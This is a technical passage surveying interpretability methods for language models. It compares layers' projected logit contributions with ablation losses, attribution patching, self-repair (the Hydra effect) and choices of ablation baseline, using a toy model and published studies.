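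They trust the logit difference most, because it is unaffected by components that raise both answers' logits equally and is nearly linear in the layers' outputs. It can mislead in denoising experiments, where the corrupted model gives the wrong answer a higher logit. A replacement that only damages the model can lower that logit and look like a recovery. They advise checking the individual logits and calculating several measures at once, since each takes almost no extra compute after the run.

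Another option is to score the ablated model against the full model's predictions instead of the correct answers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) does this because the aim is to explain the model, including its errors. KL divergence has the same advantage, but any change in the predicted distribution makes it positive, so it doesn't show whether the layer raised or lowered a token's probability.

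The centred logit is the obvious choice for comparison with the projected contribution because it puts both scores in the same units and needs no second token. However, layer P gets credit for "Paris" under this measure, although it did nothing to favour "Paris" over another city. Also measuring the logit difference between "Paris" and its most plausible rival would show this.

### Estimating the loss from a gradient

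Exact ablation needs a separate run for every layer, prompt and baseline. A cheaper method, called attribution patching, estimates all the losses for a prompt from one ordinary run and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find gradients. The gradient of Y with respect to a layer's output gives the rate at which the token's centred logit changes as each entry of that output changes. If x is the clean output and b the baseline, then

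estimated loss = gradient · (x − b)

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains. It assumes that the model's output changes linearly between the clean and ablated states. The gradient accounts for how later layers respond, at least for small changes. With those layers and the normaliser held fixed in the gradient calculation and b set to zero, the formula gives exactly the projected contribution.

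For the Chinchilla experiment, the method would need only one backward pass per prompt beyond what projection needs. But its estimate can be far off when the change is large. In the toy model, the gradient of the centred logit with respect to a is 0.0192 in the clean run. Multiplying this by 6 gives an estimated drop of 0.115, but the real drop is 0.193. Layers B and M respond linearly, so the whole error comes from the normaliser. As a falls, the stream gets shorter and each further unit removed from a lowers the centred logit more, which the gradient at a = 6 doesn't capture.

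Taking the gradient halfway, at a = 3, gives 0.181. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports a similar improvement from midpoint gradients when the replacement covers the whole stream at one position. More thorough versions average the gradient over several points along the path from the original output to its replacement, and each point adds computation.

The gradient's error is worst where a function has saturated, or gone flat. Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two positions, and the first scores 6 higher than the second. Softmax gives the first a weight of 0.9975. If the replacement reverses the gap to −6, that weight falls to 0.0025. But the slope at the starting point is only about 0.0025 per unit, so over the 12-unit change the gradient predicts a fall of 0.03 instead of 0.995. The layer that controls those scores would seem almost irrelevant. Li and Janson object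 to gradients for this reason, calling them "inherently local".

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in 14 combinations of model and task, with models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest real effects in each case, mostly attention heads, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of the real effects. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th by real patching and 27th by gradient, and the gradient underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Their score was the log-probability of the correct token, which itself flattens as the token's probability approaches 1, so the figures may not apply to centred logits.

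Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the later parts of the network respond, rather than to curvature in the component itself. They correct for this by adding the next term of the Taylor series, which requires one more backward pass for each component. In the toy model, that would move the estimate from 0.115 to 0.163. In their tests on comparing numbers, the correction cut the error for Gemma-2-2B from 7.4% to 0.6%. It helped much less on factual prompts, where the error for Pythia-410M fell from 68.7% to 65.6% and the errors for the other four models tested stayed above 35%. On one task, the correction more than doubled the error until they divided the correction into smaller steps.

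In a follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the errors in many components' estimates have the same sign on a single prompt. They patch a small sample of components exactly and shift all the other estimates by the sample's median error. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this gave 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly.

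Tests on whole layers also give mixed results. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares gradient estimates with real patching, layer by layer, in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In one model, π0.5, it finds no significant correlation between the estimates and the patching results (r = 0.089). For instructions with an altered direction, the gradient estimate was the largest positive effect of any alteration, but the effect measured by patching was negative.

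Gradients are therefore useful for narrowing thousands of neurons or heads down to candidates that exact ablation can check. For the layers of one small model on one prompt, exact ablation is fast enough that there is little reason to rely on gradients.

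## What happens when both measures are taken on the same layers

A toy model can show that the two measurements can disagree, but not how often they do in a trained network. McGrath and colleagues took both measurements on every layer of their Chinchilla model, and the results differed for most layers. They traced much of the difference to later layers, whose outputs changed after an ablation in ways that partly compensated for it.

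### The experiment

DeepMind trained the 32-block model without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. This matters because other researchers had suggested dropout as the reason GPT-2 made up for missing attention heads.

The prompts are unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". McGrath and colleagues say they come from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues published in 2022 to test methods for editing a model's knowledge. They may well come instead from Known-Facts, a smaller file from the same project. The experiment used 1,209 prompts. CounterFact has more than 20,000 entries, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that Known-Facts has exactly 1,209. In either case, each prompt tests recall of a single fact.

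For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues took both measurements at the last position on all 64 attention and MLP layers. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. Their ablation scores appear here with the sign reversed, to show the loss from removing a layer, so a positive number means support under both measures.

One would expect the loss to be at least as large as the projected contribution. Removing a layer takes away what it wrote toward the token, and it may also deprive later layers of information they need to support the token themselves. For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found the opposite: the loss was smaller than the projected contribution. The two measures also correlated poorly in all but the late layers. (With the signs as their formulas define them, the projection would exceed the ablation score for every supportive layer,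 simply because one is positive and the other negative. The comparison is informative only with the signs aligned, which is evidently how they mean it.)

### Tracing the missing loss

The final stream is a sum, so if removing a term lowers the logit by less than that term contributed, something else must have changed. To find out what, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and recalculated the projected contribution of every layer in the ablated run. Layers before the ablated one can't change, and the ablated layer's own contribution should fall to about zero. Any other difference is a later layer's response to the ablation.

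In one example, they ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then wrote much more toward the token than in the clean run, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads in place of severed ones, and the name now covers all of the later layers' compensation. Several MLP layers wrote against the token in the clean run and did so less after the ablation.

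McGrath and colleagues call the evidence from such examples "largely anecdotal", so they ran the same analysis for every layer and prompt. They add up the changes in all the later layers to get the compensatory effect. With C for the projected contribution of an output:

compensatory effect = sum over later layers of [C(output after ablation) − C(clean output)]

When the ablated layer is an attention layer, the MLP layer in the same block counts as a later layer. If the normaliser stays fixed and the baseline contributes nothing to the token, then

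loss on removal = projected contribution − compensatory effect

A positive compensatory effect means the later layers offset part of the loss. If the missing information only made those layers work less well, as one would expect, the effect would be negative and the loss would be larger than the projected contribution.

This method detects only changes in what later layers contribute to one predicted token. McGrath and colleagues note that attention layer 20 might also be replacing other information that the ablated layer would have supplied to the rest of the network. Testing this would require further ablations.

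### How much the later layers restore

The results depend heavily on the layer's depth. Early layers had almost no direct effect, and removing one lowered the logit by more than its projected contribution. For very late layers, the effect was almost entirely direct, since few layers come after them. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a middle layer contributed 2 to the token's centred logit, removing it would lower that logit by only about 0.6.

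For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues also fitted a straight line across the prompts to predict the compensatory effect from the layer's direct effect. The slope was less than 1 for every layer past layer 13, so the downstream layers didn't fully restore the output. The line fitted best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance.

The 92% figure means that the amount layer 23 had written toward the token on a given prompt almost determined how much the later layers made up, not that they restored 92% of the loss. If they always restored exactly 10% of the loss, the variance explained would be 100%.

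The distinction helps explain why the two measures can correlate so poorly. If later layers always restored 70% of the projected contribution, the loss would always be the other 30%, and the correlation would be perfect. Only variation in the percentage restored can lower the correlation. Even a small variation has a large effect, because it changes the remaining 30% by a larger proportion.

For example, if we ignore the normaliser and the baseline, a slope of 0.7 gives a correlation of about 0.82 between projected contribution and loss across prompts when the line explains 92% of the variance in the compensation. The correlation is only 0.39 when the line explains half the variance.

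The source of the compensation also changes with depth. After ablations of early layers, later attention layers account for more of it. For ablations at layer 22, the MLP layers respond more predictably, and at layer 23 almost all the compensation comes from MLP layers that lower the token's logit by less than before. The most regular compensation in the study therefore involves little of the behavior that the Hydra effect was named for, in which one attention layer contributes more when another is removed.

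### Two minimal circuits

McGrath and colleagues use two simple circuits to show how a component can have a direct effect but no total effect. In both, the input sets a value u, and a first component writes x, which equals u in the clean run. A second component reads x and writes f, and the output is y = x + f. Removing the first component sets x to 0.

In the erasure circuit, the second component always writes the negative of what it reads, so f = −x. In the self-repair circuit, it writes nothing when x = u and writes u otherwise.

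| Circuit | f in the clean run | f after removal | y in the clean run | y after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | u | u | u |

Removing the first component never changes y, although that component wrote u toward y. In the erasure circuit, the output is always zero because the second component cancels the first. In the self-repair circuit, the output is always u because the second component writes u when the first is removed.

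The compensatory effect is the same in both circuits because the second component's output rises by u in each. The circuits differ in the clean run, where the erasing component writes against the output and the backup component writes nothing. Telling which circuit the later layers resemble therefore requires their projected contributions in the clean run as well as their changes after the ablation.

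A negative contribution in the clean run is weak evidence of erasure on its own, though. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) breaks models into much smaller components and finds that thousands of them write against any given token in any context. The ratio of negative to positive contributions is almost the same for a token that narrowly lost and the competitor that beat it, with a difference of at most 0.02 in every model. About half of this opposition in GPT-2, and a quarter in Gemma-3 and Qwen, is a constant for each component that doesn't depend on the text. In the Chinchilla experiment, the better evidence for erasure is that the MLP layers wrote less against the token once the attention layer that promoted it was removed.

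### Where the toy model's loss goes

The toy model contains a partial version of each circuit. MLP layer M erases part of what attention layer A wrote, and attention layer B acts as a backup for A. However, B responds gradually, while the backup component in the self-repair circuit switches on all at once.

The difference of 1.140 between A's projected contribution and its loss on removal comes from B, M and the normaliser, and one can divide it among them in more than one way:

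| Change in the first token's centred logit | Normaliser changed last | Normaliser changed before B and M respond |
|---|---|---|
| A's direct contribution removed | −1.333 | −1.333 |
| B writes 3 instead of 1 | +0.444 | +0.696 |
| M writes 0 instead of −2 | +0.444 | +0.696 |
| Normaliser falls from 3 to 1.915 | +0.252 | −0.252 |
| Total (before rounding) | −0.193 | −0.193 |

In the first account, the normaliser stays at 3 while B and M respond, and each restores 0.444. The token's centred logit is then 0.444. Letting the normaliser fall to its new value scales the logit up to 0.696.

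In the second account, the normaliser falls right after A is removed, when the token's centred logit is −0.444. Dividing by a smaller normaliser makes a negative logit more negative, so this step adds to the loss instead of offsetting it. B and M then restore more because the model divides their outputs by 1.915 rather than 3. The order of the accounting determines whether the normaliser offsets the loss or adds to it.

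The same choice affects measurements on real models. McGrath and colleagues don't specify whether, after an ablation, they fix the normaliser at its value from the clean run or from the ablated one, so a figure like 70% isn't fully defined. In the toy model, using the clean normaliser throughout gives a compensatory effect of 0.889, or 67% of the direct loss. If the ablated run uses its own normaliser, the effect is 1.267, or 95%. One layer out of 64 usually makes up a much smaller part of the stream than A does in the toy model, so the choice probably matters less in Chinchilla.

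### Does it hold in other models?

DeepMind hasn't released the Chinchilla model, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on it. The prompts all test factual recall, and McGrath and colleagues ask how common the effect is across the text a model trains on and whether prompt length matters. They also ablated whole layers, which can hide differences in how the heads and neurons inside a layer respond.

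*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) points out that research on the Hydra effect has mostly studied the flow of information to the final token. The paper also finds redundancy long before the prediction, among the layers that process the words naming a person or thing. Retrieving each fact requires several of these layers.

Later studies on open models cover parts of the Chinchilla experiment, but none of those described here repeats all of it on a language model. In the closest, *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) took both measurements on all 64 attention and MLP layers of two reward models with 8 billion parameters. Reward models, which help to train chatbots, give an answer a single score for quality, so Nadaf projected each layer's output onto the direction that determines the score instead of onto a token. To ablate a layer, Nadaf replaced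 its output for a preferred answer with its output for a worse one.

The two measures ranked the layers very differently. Nadaf tested one pair of answers for each of three qualities in each model. The rank correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125; a correlation of 1 would mean the same order. In the most extreme case, the last three MLP layers had the largest projected contributions but almost no effect when replaced. Replacing the first MLP layer had the largest effect, changing the score by 30.31.

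Nadaf attributes the disagreement between the measures to parallel routes through the network, which make up for the late MLP layers. That can't explain the result for the last MLP layer, which had a projected contribution of 5.60, because no layer comes after it and only the final normalisation could offset its removal. A mismatch between the measurements seems more likely. The projections cover only the last token, while the replacements cover the whole text, and two different answers don't line up word for word. This could also explain part of the first MLP layer's lead. A change of 30 is almost five times the average difference between better and worse answers in that category, which suggests that the replacement disrupted the model's processing of the text in general. The experiment confirms that the two rankings can differ in open models, but it doesn't show that compensation is the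 reason.

Projection and ablation can also produce similar rankings. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) finds close agreement between them on its own prompts, though for single attention heads rather than whole layers.

Other studies measure how skipping a layer changes the later layers, without projecting that change onto a token. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one block of Llama 3.1 70B at a time on ten math problems and measured how far each later block's output moved, relative to its original length. Skipping a block in the first half of the network changed later blocks considerably. Blocks in the second half had little influence on one another, although they mattered about as much to the prediction as those in the first half. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the same test to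 Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and likewise concludes that models underuse their depth.

This may be compatible with the Chinchilla result, where compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, in the second half, because compensation requires a change in only one direction. Suppose a layer's output has length 10, and a part of length 1 points against the token. Removing that part changes the output by only 10% of its length, but the output no longer has any component against the token. The models and prompts also differ, so these results neither confirm nor contradict the Chinchilla figures.

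Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a direct response between neighbouring blocks. They measured the cosine similarity of the blocks' outputs, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average for adjacent blocks was about −0.2, so on average each block partly reversed the previous block's output. When they removed a block's output from the next block's input, the similarity became positive, which means the next block now wrote in the direction of the missing output. This effect was strongest in early layers.

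This pattern resembles the compensation in Chinchilla, but Patrawala and colleagues tested only the next block and measured whole vectors rather than support for a token. They didn't find the pattern in GPT-2, which does compensate for missing attention heads, so compensation can't depend on neighbouring blocks correcting each other in this way.

Some evidence from open models also suggests that late layers write against a token. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applied the logit lens to models counting characters. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP layer in the second-to-last block lowered the probability of the correct count by about 4 percentage points, the last attention layer by 9 and the last MLP layer by 8. In Chinchilla, however, the MLP layers wrote against the model's own top choice, whether or not it was correct. The Qwen2.5-3B readings come from ordinary runs, so they don't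 show whether the layers would write less against the answer if an earlier layer stopped promoting it.

Work on an image model suggests that a full repetition should include a control for the size of the disturbance. Without one, later layers might be responding to any disturbance of a certain size, regardless of what the missing layer had computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations with disturbances of the same size at the same place that were unrelated to the block's computation. The compensation depended on the block's content, not only on the size of the change. McGrath and colleagues report no such control for Chinchilla.

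*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped layers in models that predict missing labels in tables, and read out a prediction after each remaining layer. In some models, performance dropped after the skipped layer and recovered in later layers, which the paper describes as self-repair. But performance could also recover if the later layers' outputs were exactly the same as in the clean run and were enough without the skipped layer. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing each later layer's output with and without the skip.

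## What to put in place of the layer's output

The result of an ablation can depend heavily on the baseline. In the toy model, replacing attention layer A's output with zero gave a loss of 0.193, while other common baselines gave 0.072 or 0.222 for the same layer, prompt and token. The numbers differ because "without the layer" can mean that the layer wrote nothing, that it wrote what it usually writes, or that it wrote what it would have written in another text.

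### The standard replacements

Here, x(p) is the layer's output on prompt p, and b is the baseline. Some baselines need a reference set, a collection of prompts that represents the ordinary range of inputs.

| Replacement | Baseline b | Preparation | Runs per layer and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | None | 1 |
| Mean | Average of x(p′) over the reference set | One run per reference prompt | 1 |
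| Noise | x(p) plus a random vector | Choosing the noise level | Several |
| Resample | x(p′), with p′ drawn at random from the reference set | One run per donor prompt | Several |
| Matched counterfactual | x(π(p)), where π(p) is an edited copy of p | Writing and running an edited copy of each prompt | 1 |
| Optimal constant | The vector that keeps predictions over the reference set closest to the clean ones | Training a vector for each layer | 1 |

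Zero ablation removes everything the layer adds to the stream, including anything it adds in every context. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that this is the same as deleting the layer, since layers only add to the stream. McGrath and colleagues use zero as their example when they introduce ablation. Another advantage of zero is that the result doesn't depend on the choice of reference prompts.

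Replacing a layer's output with zero isn't necessarily neutral. If a layer writes much the same large vector in every context, later layers have adapted to it during training, and removing it can disrupt them even if it carried no information about the prompt. Zeroing the output also tends to shorten the residual stream vector, which shrinks the final normaliser. Li and Janson argue that zero would be neutral in a model trained with dropout, because such a model has learned to treat zero as missing information. This is probably only partly true, because ordinary dropout zeroes scattered entries rather than a layer's whole output.

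Mean ablation keeps the layer's average output and removes whatever is specific to the prompt. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe it as replacing the component with a fixed bias. In an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, a vector of 768 numbers replaces about 4.7 million weights. Li and Janson show that if the rest of the model were linear in the layer's output, with coefficients unrelated to that output, no constant would bring the model's output closer to the clean output, in average squared distance, than the mean. Real transformers are not linear, and the average of many outputs may be a vector that the layer never produces.

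Li and Janson average the layer's output over 20,000 samples, computing a separate mean for each token position. However, only the longest prompt has tokens at the last positions, so the mean there would be that prompt's own output. They therefore pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

Resample ablation replaces the layer's output with one it produced on another prompt (the donor). This removes the information about the current prompt but adds information about the donor. Rushing and Nanda use this method, as do McGrath and colleagues, who advise using a reasonably large sample of donors.

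A matched counterfactual changes only the part of the prompt under study. For example, Hanna and colleagues' "01" years remove the information about which years are valid, but the layer can still support two-digit numbers in general because both versions of the prompt require one. In the toy model, suppose A writes 4 toward the token because the sentence requires a city and another 2 because of the particular city. A counterfactual about another city might leave the 4 in place, and the loss would then be only 0.044. This is the right measure of how much the layer contributed to the choice of city, but it understates the layer's overall contribution to the token.

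Zhang and Nanda recommend matched counterfactuals for language models, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, but some prompts have no suitable match. When a method replaces outputs at every position, the two prompts must line up word for word. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it, so the output for "city" would replace the output for "in". The same problem arises with misspelled words, and with directions whose steps come in a different order. It matters less when the method replaces only the output at the last position, as in the Chinchilla experiment.

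Adding noise to a layer's output removes some of its information, depending on the noise level, and inserts a random signal that may be unlike anything the layer produces. Meng and colleagues popularized the use of noise with their 2022 study of factual recall, although they added it to the prompt's embeddings rather than to a layer's output.

### Four contexts in the toy model

Suppose the reference set for the toy model contains four contexts that differ only in a, the value attention layer A writes. In three of them, including the prompt under study, a is 6. In the fourth it is −6, so the mean of a is 3.

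| What replaces A's output | Centred logit of the first token | Loss on removal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean run) | 0.889 | – |
| Zero | 0.696 | 0.193 |
| Mean (a = 3) | 0.816 | 0.072 |
| A donor with a = 6 | 0.889 | 0 |
| A donor with a = −6 | 0 | 0.889 |
| Resample (average over the four donors) | 0.667 | 0.222 |

The mean output and the resampled outputs come from the same four contexts, but the resample loss is three times as large. The effect of an average output equals the average of the outputs' effects only if the rest of the model is linear. Layers B and M respond linearly here, so the normaliser causes the whole difference. With the normaliser fixed at 3, both losses would be 0.222.

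No single donor gives a loss near the resample average of 0.222. Three donors favour the same token as strongly as the original context does, so using them removes nothing. The fourth makes A write against the token. An experimenter who drew only one donor would conclude either that A is irrelevant or that it accounts for all of the token's support. In a real model, donors that favour the same token would also make a layer look unimportant, which is a reason to choose donor prompts with answers that differ from the original's and to report how much the loss varies between donors.

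### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can damage a prediction. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers would have used. Spoofing gives those layers false information. They may then respond as if the prompt were different, or the false information may conflict with what other layers supply and put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

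A classifier with two possible inputs, each with its own label, illustrates the difference between removing information and spoofing, which means giving the model false information. The classifier relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. Without that component's information, it should give each label a probability of 50%, so the KL divergence from its clean prediction would be ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component's output is replaced with its output for the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label and the divergence is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information, so the larger divergence in the second case is due to spoofing.

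Researchers more often worry that ablation puts a model "out of distribution", meaning that it produces a combination of internal values that never arises from real text. Li and Janson consider this criterion too crude. The values inside a network are so closely related that changing almost any of them creates a new combination, but many of these changes are harmless because later layers respond to the new value as they did to the old one. Even a normal output can give later layers false information, as the classifier example shows.

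Ideally, a measure of a layer's contribution would count the damage from deletion and leave out the damage from spoofing. The donor with a = −6 shows how large the damage from spoofing can be. If we treat zero as neutral in the toy model, removing A's support accounts for 0.193 of the loss, and making A oppose the token accounts for the remaining 0.696.

### The constant that does the least damage

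Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done without the component. They restrict the comparison to what they call total ablation, in which the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt. This includes zero, mean and resample ablation, but excludes noise and matched counterfactuals because those replacements still carry some information about the original prompt.

If two total ablations remove all of a component's information and one does more damage, the extra damage can't be due to the missing information. They therefore look for the constant that does the least. For a constant b, let

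g(b) = average over the reference prompts of KL(clean prediction, prediction with the layer's output set to b)

The optimal constant b* is the value of b that makes g(b) smallest.

The proof that no total ablation can have a smaller average loss takes only a few steps:

1. Let B be any replacement drawn independently of the prompt. It may be random, as in resampling, or always the same, as with zero and the mean.
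2. Suppose B happens to take the value b. Because B is independent of the prompt, knowing its value doesn't change which prompts are likely, so the average loss in that case is g(b).
3. The overall loss is therefore the average of g(B) over the possible values of B.
4. By definition, g(b*) is no larger than g(b) for any b, so it is no larger than their average either.

No formula gives b* for a real model. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which finds a good constant but not a provably optimal one. They acknowledge that some spoofing may remain. If a component always sends a strong and specific signal, there may be no value that later layers would treat as an absence of information. The optimal constant might also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task, though they think this unlikely for complex tasks.

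In the toy model, the optimal constant for the four contexts is a = −0.61. The average KL divergence over the contexts is then 0.0396, compared with 0.0399 for zero, 0.0460 for the mean and 0.0804 for resampling, so the ordering agrees with the proof. But on the prompt with a = 6, the optimal constant gives a loss on removal of 0.227, which is higher than the loss for zero, the mean or the resample average. The proof concerns the average divergence over the reference set, and the constant that is best on average can be a poor substitute on a particular prompt. Loss on removal is also a different output measure from KL divergence. The optimal constant therefore does not give a lower bound for one layer's impact in one context.

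### How the baselines compare in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared the baselines on the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small. Their prompts are unfinished sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go somewhere together and Mary then hands over an object. The sentence stops just before the recipient's name, which the model should give as "John". For the matched counterfactuals, they replaced the names with other random names. They regard these counterfactuals as the best of the earlier baselines at isolating the effect of deletion, because most of the prompt stays the same. They measured how closely each alternative reproduced the counterfactuals' ranking of the heads and layers.

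| Replacement | Rank correlation with matched counterfactuals | Average KL divergence | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Matched counterfactual | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

Zero is the worst replacement of the three. For the median component, a better constant that conveyed no more information about the prompt would have avoided about 89% of the damage from zero ablation. Li and Janson's definition counts all of that avoidable damage as spoofing. The avoidable share is 67% for mean ablation and 82% for resampling.

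In the last row, the optimal and counterfactual losses are similar for a typical component, but the average counterfactual loss is more than eight times the average optimal loss. A minority of components must have far larger losses under the counterfactuals. One likely explanation is that some heads copy names and the counterfactual makes them supply a wrong one, which is a clear case of spoofing. If so, the counterfactual ranking is an imperfect standard for judging the other baselines. These figures are also weak evidence about whole layers, since most of the components were single attention heads and none was a whole attention layer.

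Experiments on circuits provide another argument for optimal constants. Researchers had already identified by hand a circuit, or set of connections, that performs this task in GPT-2 small. Li and Janson ablated everything outside it and compared the resulting loss with the loss for circuits found by an automatic search. Under the older baselines, the search found circuits with fewer connections than the manual one and 84% to 85% less loss. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the manual one. They conclude that the older baselines had made a good circuit look bad by inserting misleading values. The result could also mean that the optimal constants partly compensate for what the manual circuit lacks, since they are trained to reduce the same loss that the comparison measures.

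### Why one prompt is not enough

Optimal ablation fails if the reference set contains only the prompt under study. The best constant is then the layer's own clean output, so the loss is zero for every layer. The proof still holds, but trivially, because with only one prompt any fixed vector, including that clean output, is independent of the prompt. Mean ablation and resampling fail in the same way, because the clean output is both the mean and the only output available to sample.

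Measuring a layer's impact on one prompt with these methods therefore requires other prompts, and the result depends on which ones are chosen. Because the methods compare a layer with its own usual behaviour, a layer that makes the same contribution in every context seems unimportant. If a were 6 in all four contexts of the toy model, the mean, resample and optimal losses would all be zero, but zero ablation would still give 0.193.

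Mean ablation can easily leave part of a layer's contribution in place when the reference prompts are narrow. Suppose a layer in GPT-2 small raises the logits of all names, and every reference sentence calls for a name. The layer's mean output over those sentences also raises the logits of names, so mean ablation doesn't remove that effect. If the reference set were ordinary web text, the mean would raise those logits much less, and the loss from ablation would be larger. The smaller loss measures how much the layer helped to choose "John" over other names in this kind of sentence, and the larger one also includes its contribution to predicting a name at all. A reported loss is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the reference set.

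### Noise or another word?

The main evidence about noise comes from Zhang and Nanda's denoising experiments comparing two ways of corrupting the prompt. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary token embeddings. The other replaces the key words with similar ones, such as changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum".

They first tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject's name. With noise, recovery peaked clearly around layer 16, which would suggest that the model retrieves facts there. The peak was much less pronounced with replaced words, and across window sizes the peak with noise was two to five times higher. The two methods also identified different attention heads as important when GPT-2 small had to complete sentences with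 the right name.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms instead of only hiding the answer. In the name task, certain late attention heads attend to the right name and copy it. On clean prompts, these heads gave that name an average of 0.58 of their attention. When the corrupted prompt was another valid sentence, they behaved the same way, but with the two names' roles switched. With noise, they split their attention between the names, giving one 0.26 and the other 0.21.

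The damage from noise was also harder to reverse. Restoring the clean outputs of the earlier heads that guide these name-copying heads recovered the full logit difference between the two names when a word had been replaced, but only about half of it (0.49) when noise had been added. Something else in the noisy run must still have been interfering with the copying.

They recommend replacing words where possible, and using noise when no similar word has the same number of tokens. They don't claim that the results with noise are illusory. For some arithmetic problems in another model, GPT-J, replacing words gave a sharper peak than adding noise. These experiments corrupt the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of adding noise to a single layer's output.

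In a similar experiment on GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson hid the subject's name either with noise or by replacing its embeddings with trained constants. With noise, restoring a window of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability of the right answer. With the constants, the maximum was 42.6%, for layers 30 to 34. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constants.

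The higher peak is partly due to the design, because the training chooses the constants that make the restoration work best. The low figures for the middle layers are more informative. These layers recovered almost nothing even under conditions chosen to favour them, so the noise had probably exaggerated their role.

### Controls for the choice of baseline

The simplest way to check whether a result depends on the baseline is to repeat the experiment with a different one. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, Li and Subramani (2026) set the outputs of groups of attention heads and MLP layers to zero in five models on six tasks. On most tasks, zeroing the components that mattered consistently for the task lowered accuracy more than zeroing a random group with the same number of heads and MLP layers. But these components were hardly specific to the task. With one of the two methods for selecting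 them, zeroing a task's own components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's components. Li and Subramani report that their conclusions held when they used mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

Even if replacing outputs with zero and replacing them with the mean give similar results in broad comparisons between large groups of components, they may rank single layers differently. The amount of damage can also differ a lot. In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) trained a method to make GPT-2 small produce less toxic text by cutting connections between its components. The method cut 12 connections when they replaced the signals with zero and 84 when they used the mean, with similar results. They also changed another setting between the two experiments, so the choice of replacement may not explain all of the difference.

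The size-matched control in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, the study of image models, also tests whether the damage from removing a block depends on what the block computed. Mean ablation changes the stream by the vector

Δ = mean output − clean output

The study compares this with adding the same vector after shuffling its entries, which keeps the vector's length but makes its direction unrelated to the block's computation.

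In the smallest MambaVision model, the shuffled changes lowered accuracy almost exactly as much as the real ablations. Removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the average difference between the real and shuffled versions was 0.016 points. The control did detect differences in DeiT-Small, another image model, where the real ablation lowered accuracy significantly more in five of the 12 layers, by up to 4.2 points.

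Shuffling can create its own problems. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled change caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with only 1.4 for the real ablation. This may be because shuffling can move large values into entries that are normally small. The study therefore also tried flipping the sign of randomly chosen entries, which leaves every entry's size unchanged. This control is weaker because about half the entries keep their sign and so match the real ablation exactly.

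The size of the change also helps explain why resampling does more damage than mean ablation. If the average squared distance from the layer's output to its mean is V, the average squared distance between two independent outputs is 2V, so resampling makes a change about √2 (1.4) times as large. In the smallest MambaVision model, resampling was significantly more damaging than mean ablation for seven of the 12 blocks and significantly less damaging for none.

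A shuffled control would be easy to add to measurements of a language model's layers, but the close match in MambaVision might not hold for centred logits. That match was in accuracy, which changes only when a different answer becomes the top one. When the study measured the log-probability of the right answer instead, the real and shuffled changes had significantly different effects for almost every block, although the differences were small.

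## When the unembedding matrix misreads a layer

Projection doesn't depend on a choice of baseline, as ablation does, but the step from a token score to a conclusion about the layer is weak. With the final normaliser held fixed, a layer's projected contribution is exactly what its output adds to the token's centred logit on the direct route. It is disputed whether that number shows what the layer did for the prediction. A layer can matter a great deal and project to almost nothing, or project strongly for reasons unrelated to the token.

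### Content in directions the matrix does not read

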